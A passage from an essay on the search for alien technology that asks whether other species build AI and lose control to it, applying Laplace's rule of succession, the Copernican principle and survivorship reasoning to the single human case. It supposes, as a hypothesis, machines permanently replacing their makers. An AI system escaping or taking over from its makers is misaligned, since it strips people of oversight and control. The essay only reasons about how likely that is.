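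Experience on Earth does provide some evidence about what other species could build, though. In 1966, the idea that machines could do much of what human minds do was a conjecture. It has since gained a great deal of support, and the same physics applies to other species. There is no comparable evidence that machines permanently replace their makers, because this hasn't happened on Earth. Charbonneau's objection therefore weakens the strong reading much more than the weak one.

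Worries about control rest on a distinction between owners who give orders and machines that carry them out. That distinction comes from human law and industry, and people pay attention to it now because they are building such machines. A species organised as a single mind might find the question of control hard to understand.

Astronomers can reply to Charbonneau that Earth is the only evidence they have, and that because they have to point their telescopes somewhere, a guess based on one case is better than a guess based on none. They can also appeal to the Copernican principle that humans are not special, though Ćirković warns that being typical doesn't mean being in a random position, since a random position in the universe would almost certainly be in the empty space between galaxies. Humans might likewise be typical of technological species in needing energy, but very unusual in how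 they share power.

An old rule of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how little one case can show. If we begin by treating every possible frequency as equally likely, and something has happened in all $n$ cases so far, the chance that it will happen in the next case is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Humans invented radio and then capable AI, so $n$ is 1 for that sequence, and the rule gives the next species a two-thirds chance of doing the same. But $n$ is 0 for machines replacing their makers, so the rule gives one half, which only reflects our initial ignorance. If humans permanently lost control next year, that figure would rise to two thirds. To reach 99.9 percent, we would need to observe 998 species lose control, without exception.

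The starting assumption is arbitrary, and a good theory can give much better predictions than counting cases. We don't need to drop a thousand apples to be confident that the next one will fall. But the theories about loss of control were developed by thinking about human societies and human-made machines, so we can't yet use them to estimate how often other species avoid it.

Human experience so far is also a poor guide to how often makers keep control of AI. Ćirković and Bradbury say that humanity's survival for about sixty years after inventing nuclear weapons is at least a vague argument against the idea that civilizations destroy themselves as soon as they discover nuclear power. The argument is weak because only a species that has survived can make it. Similarly, any biological species that studies its chances of keeping control probably still has some control, whether it will lose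 it in ten years or never.

Detecting an alien machine would show that a second species, or at least its descendants, had built AI. To learn whether the machines had also replaced their makers, astronomers would have to find out who, if anyone, controlled them.
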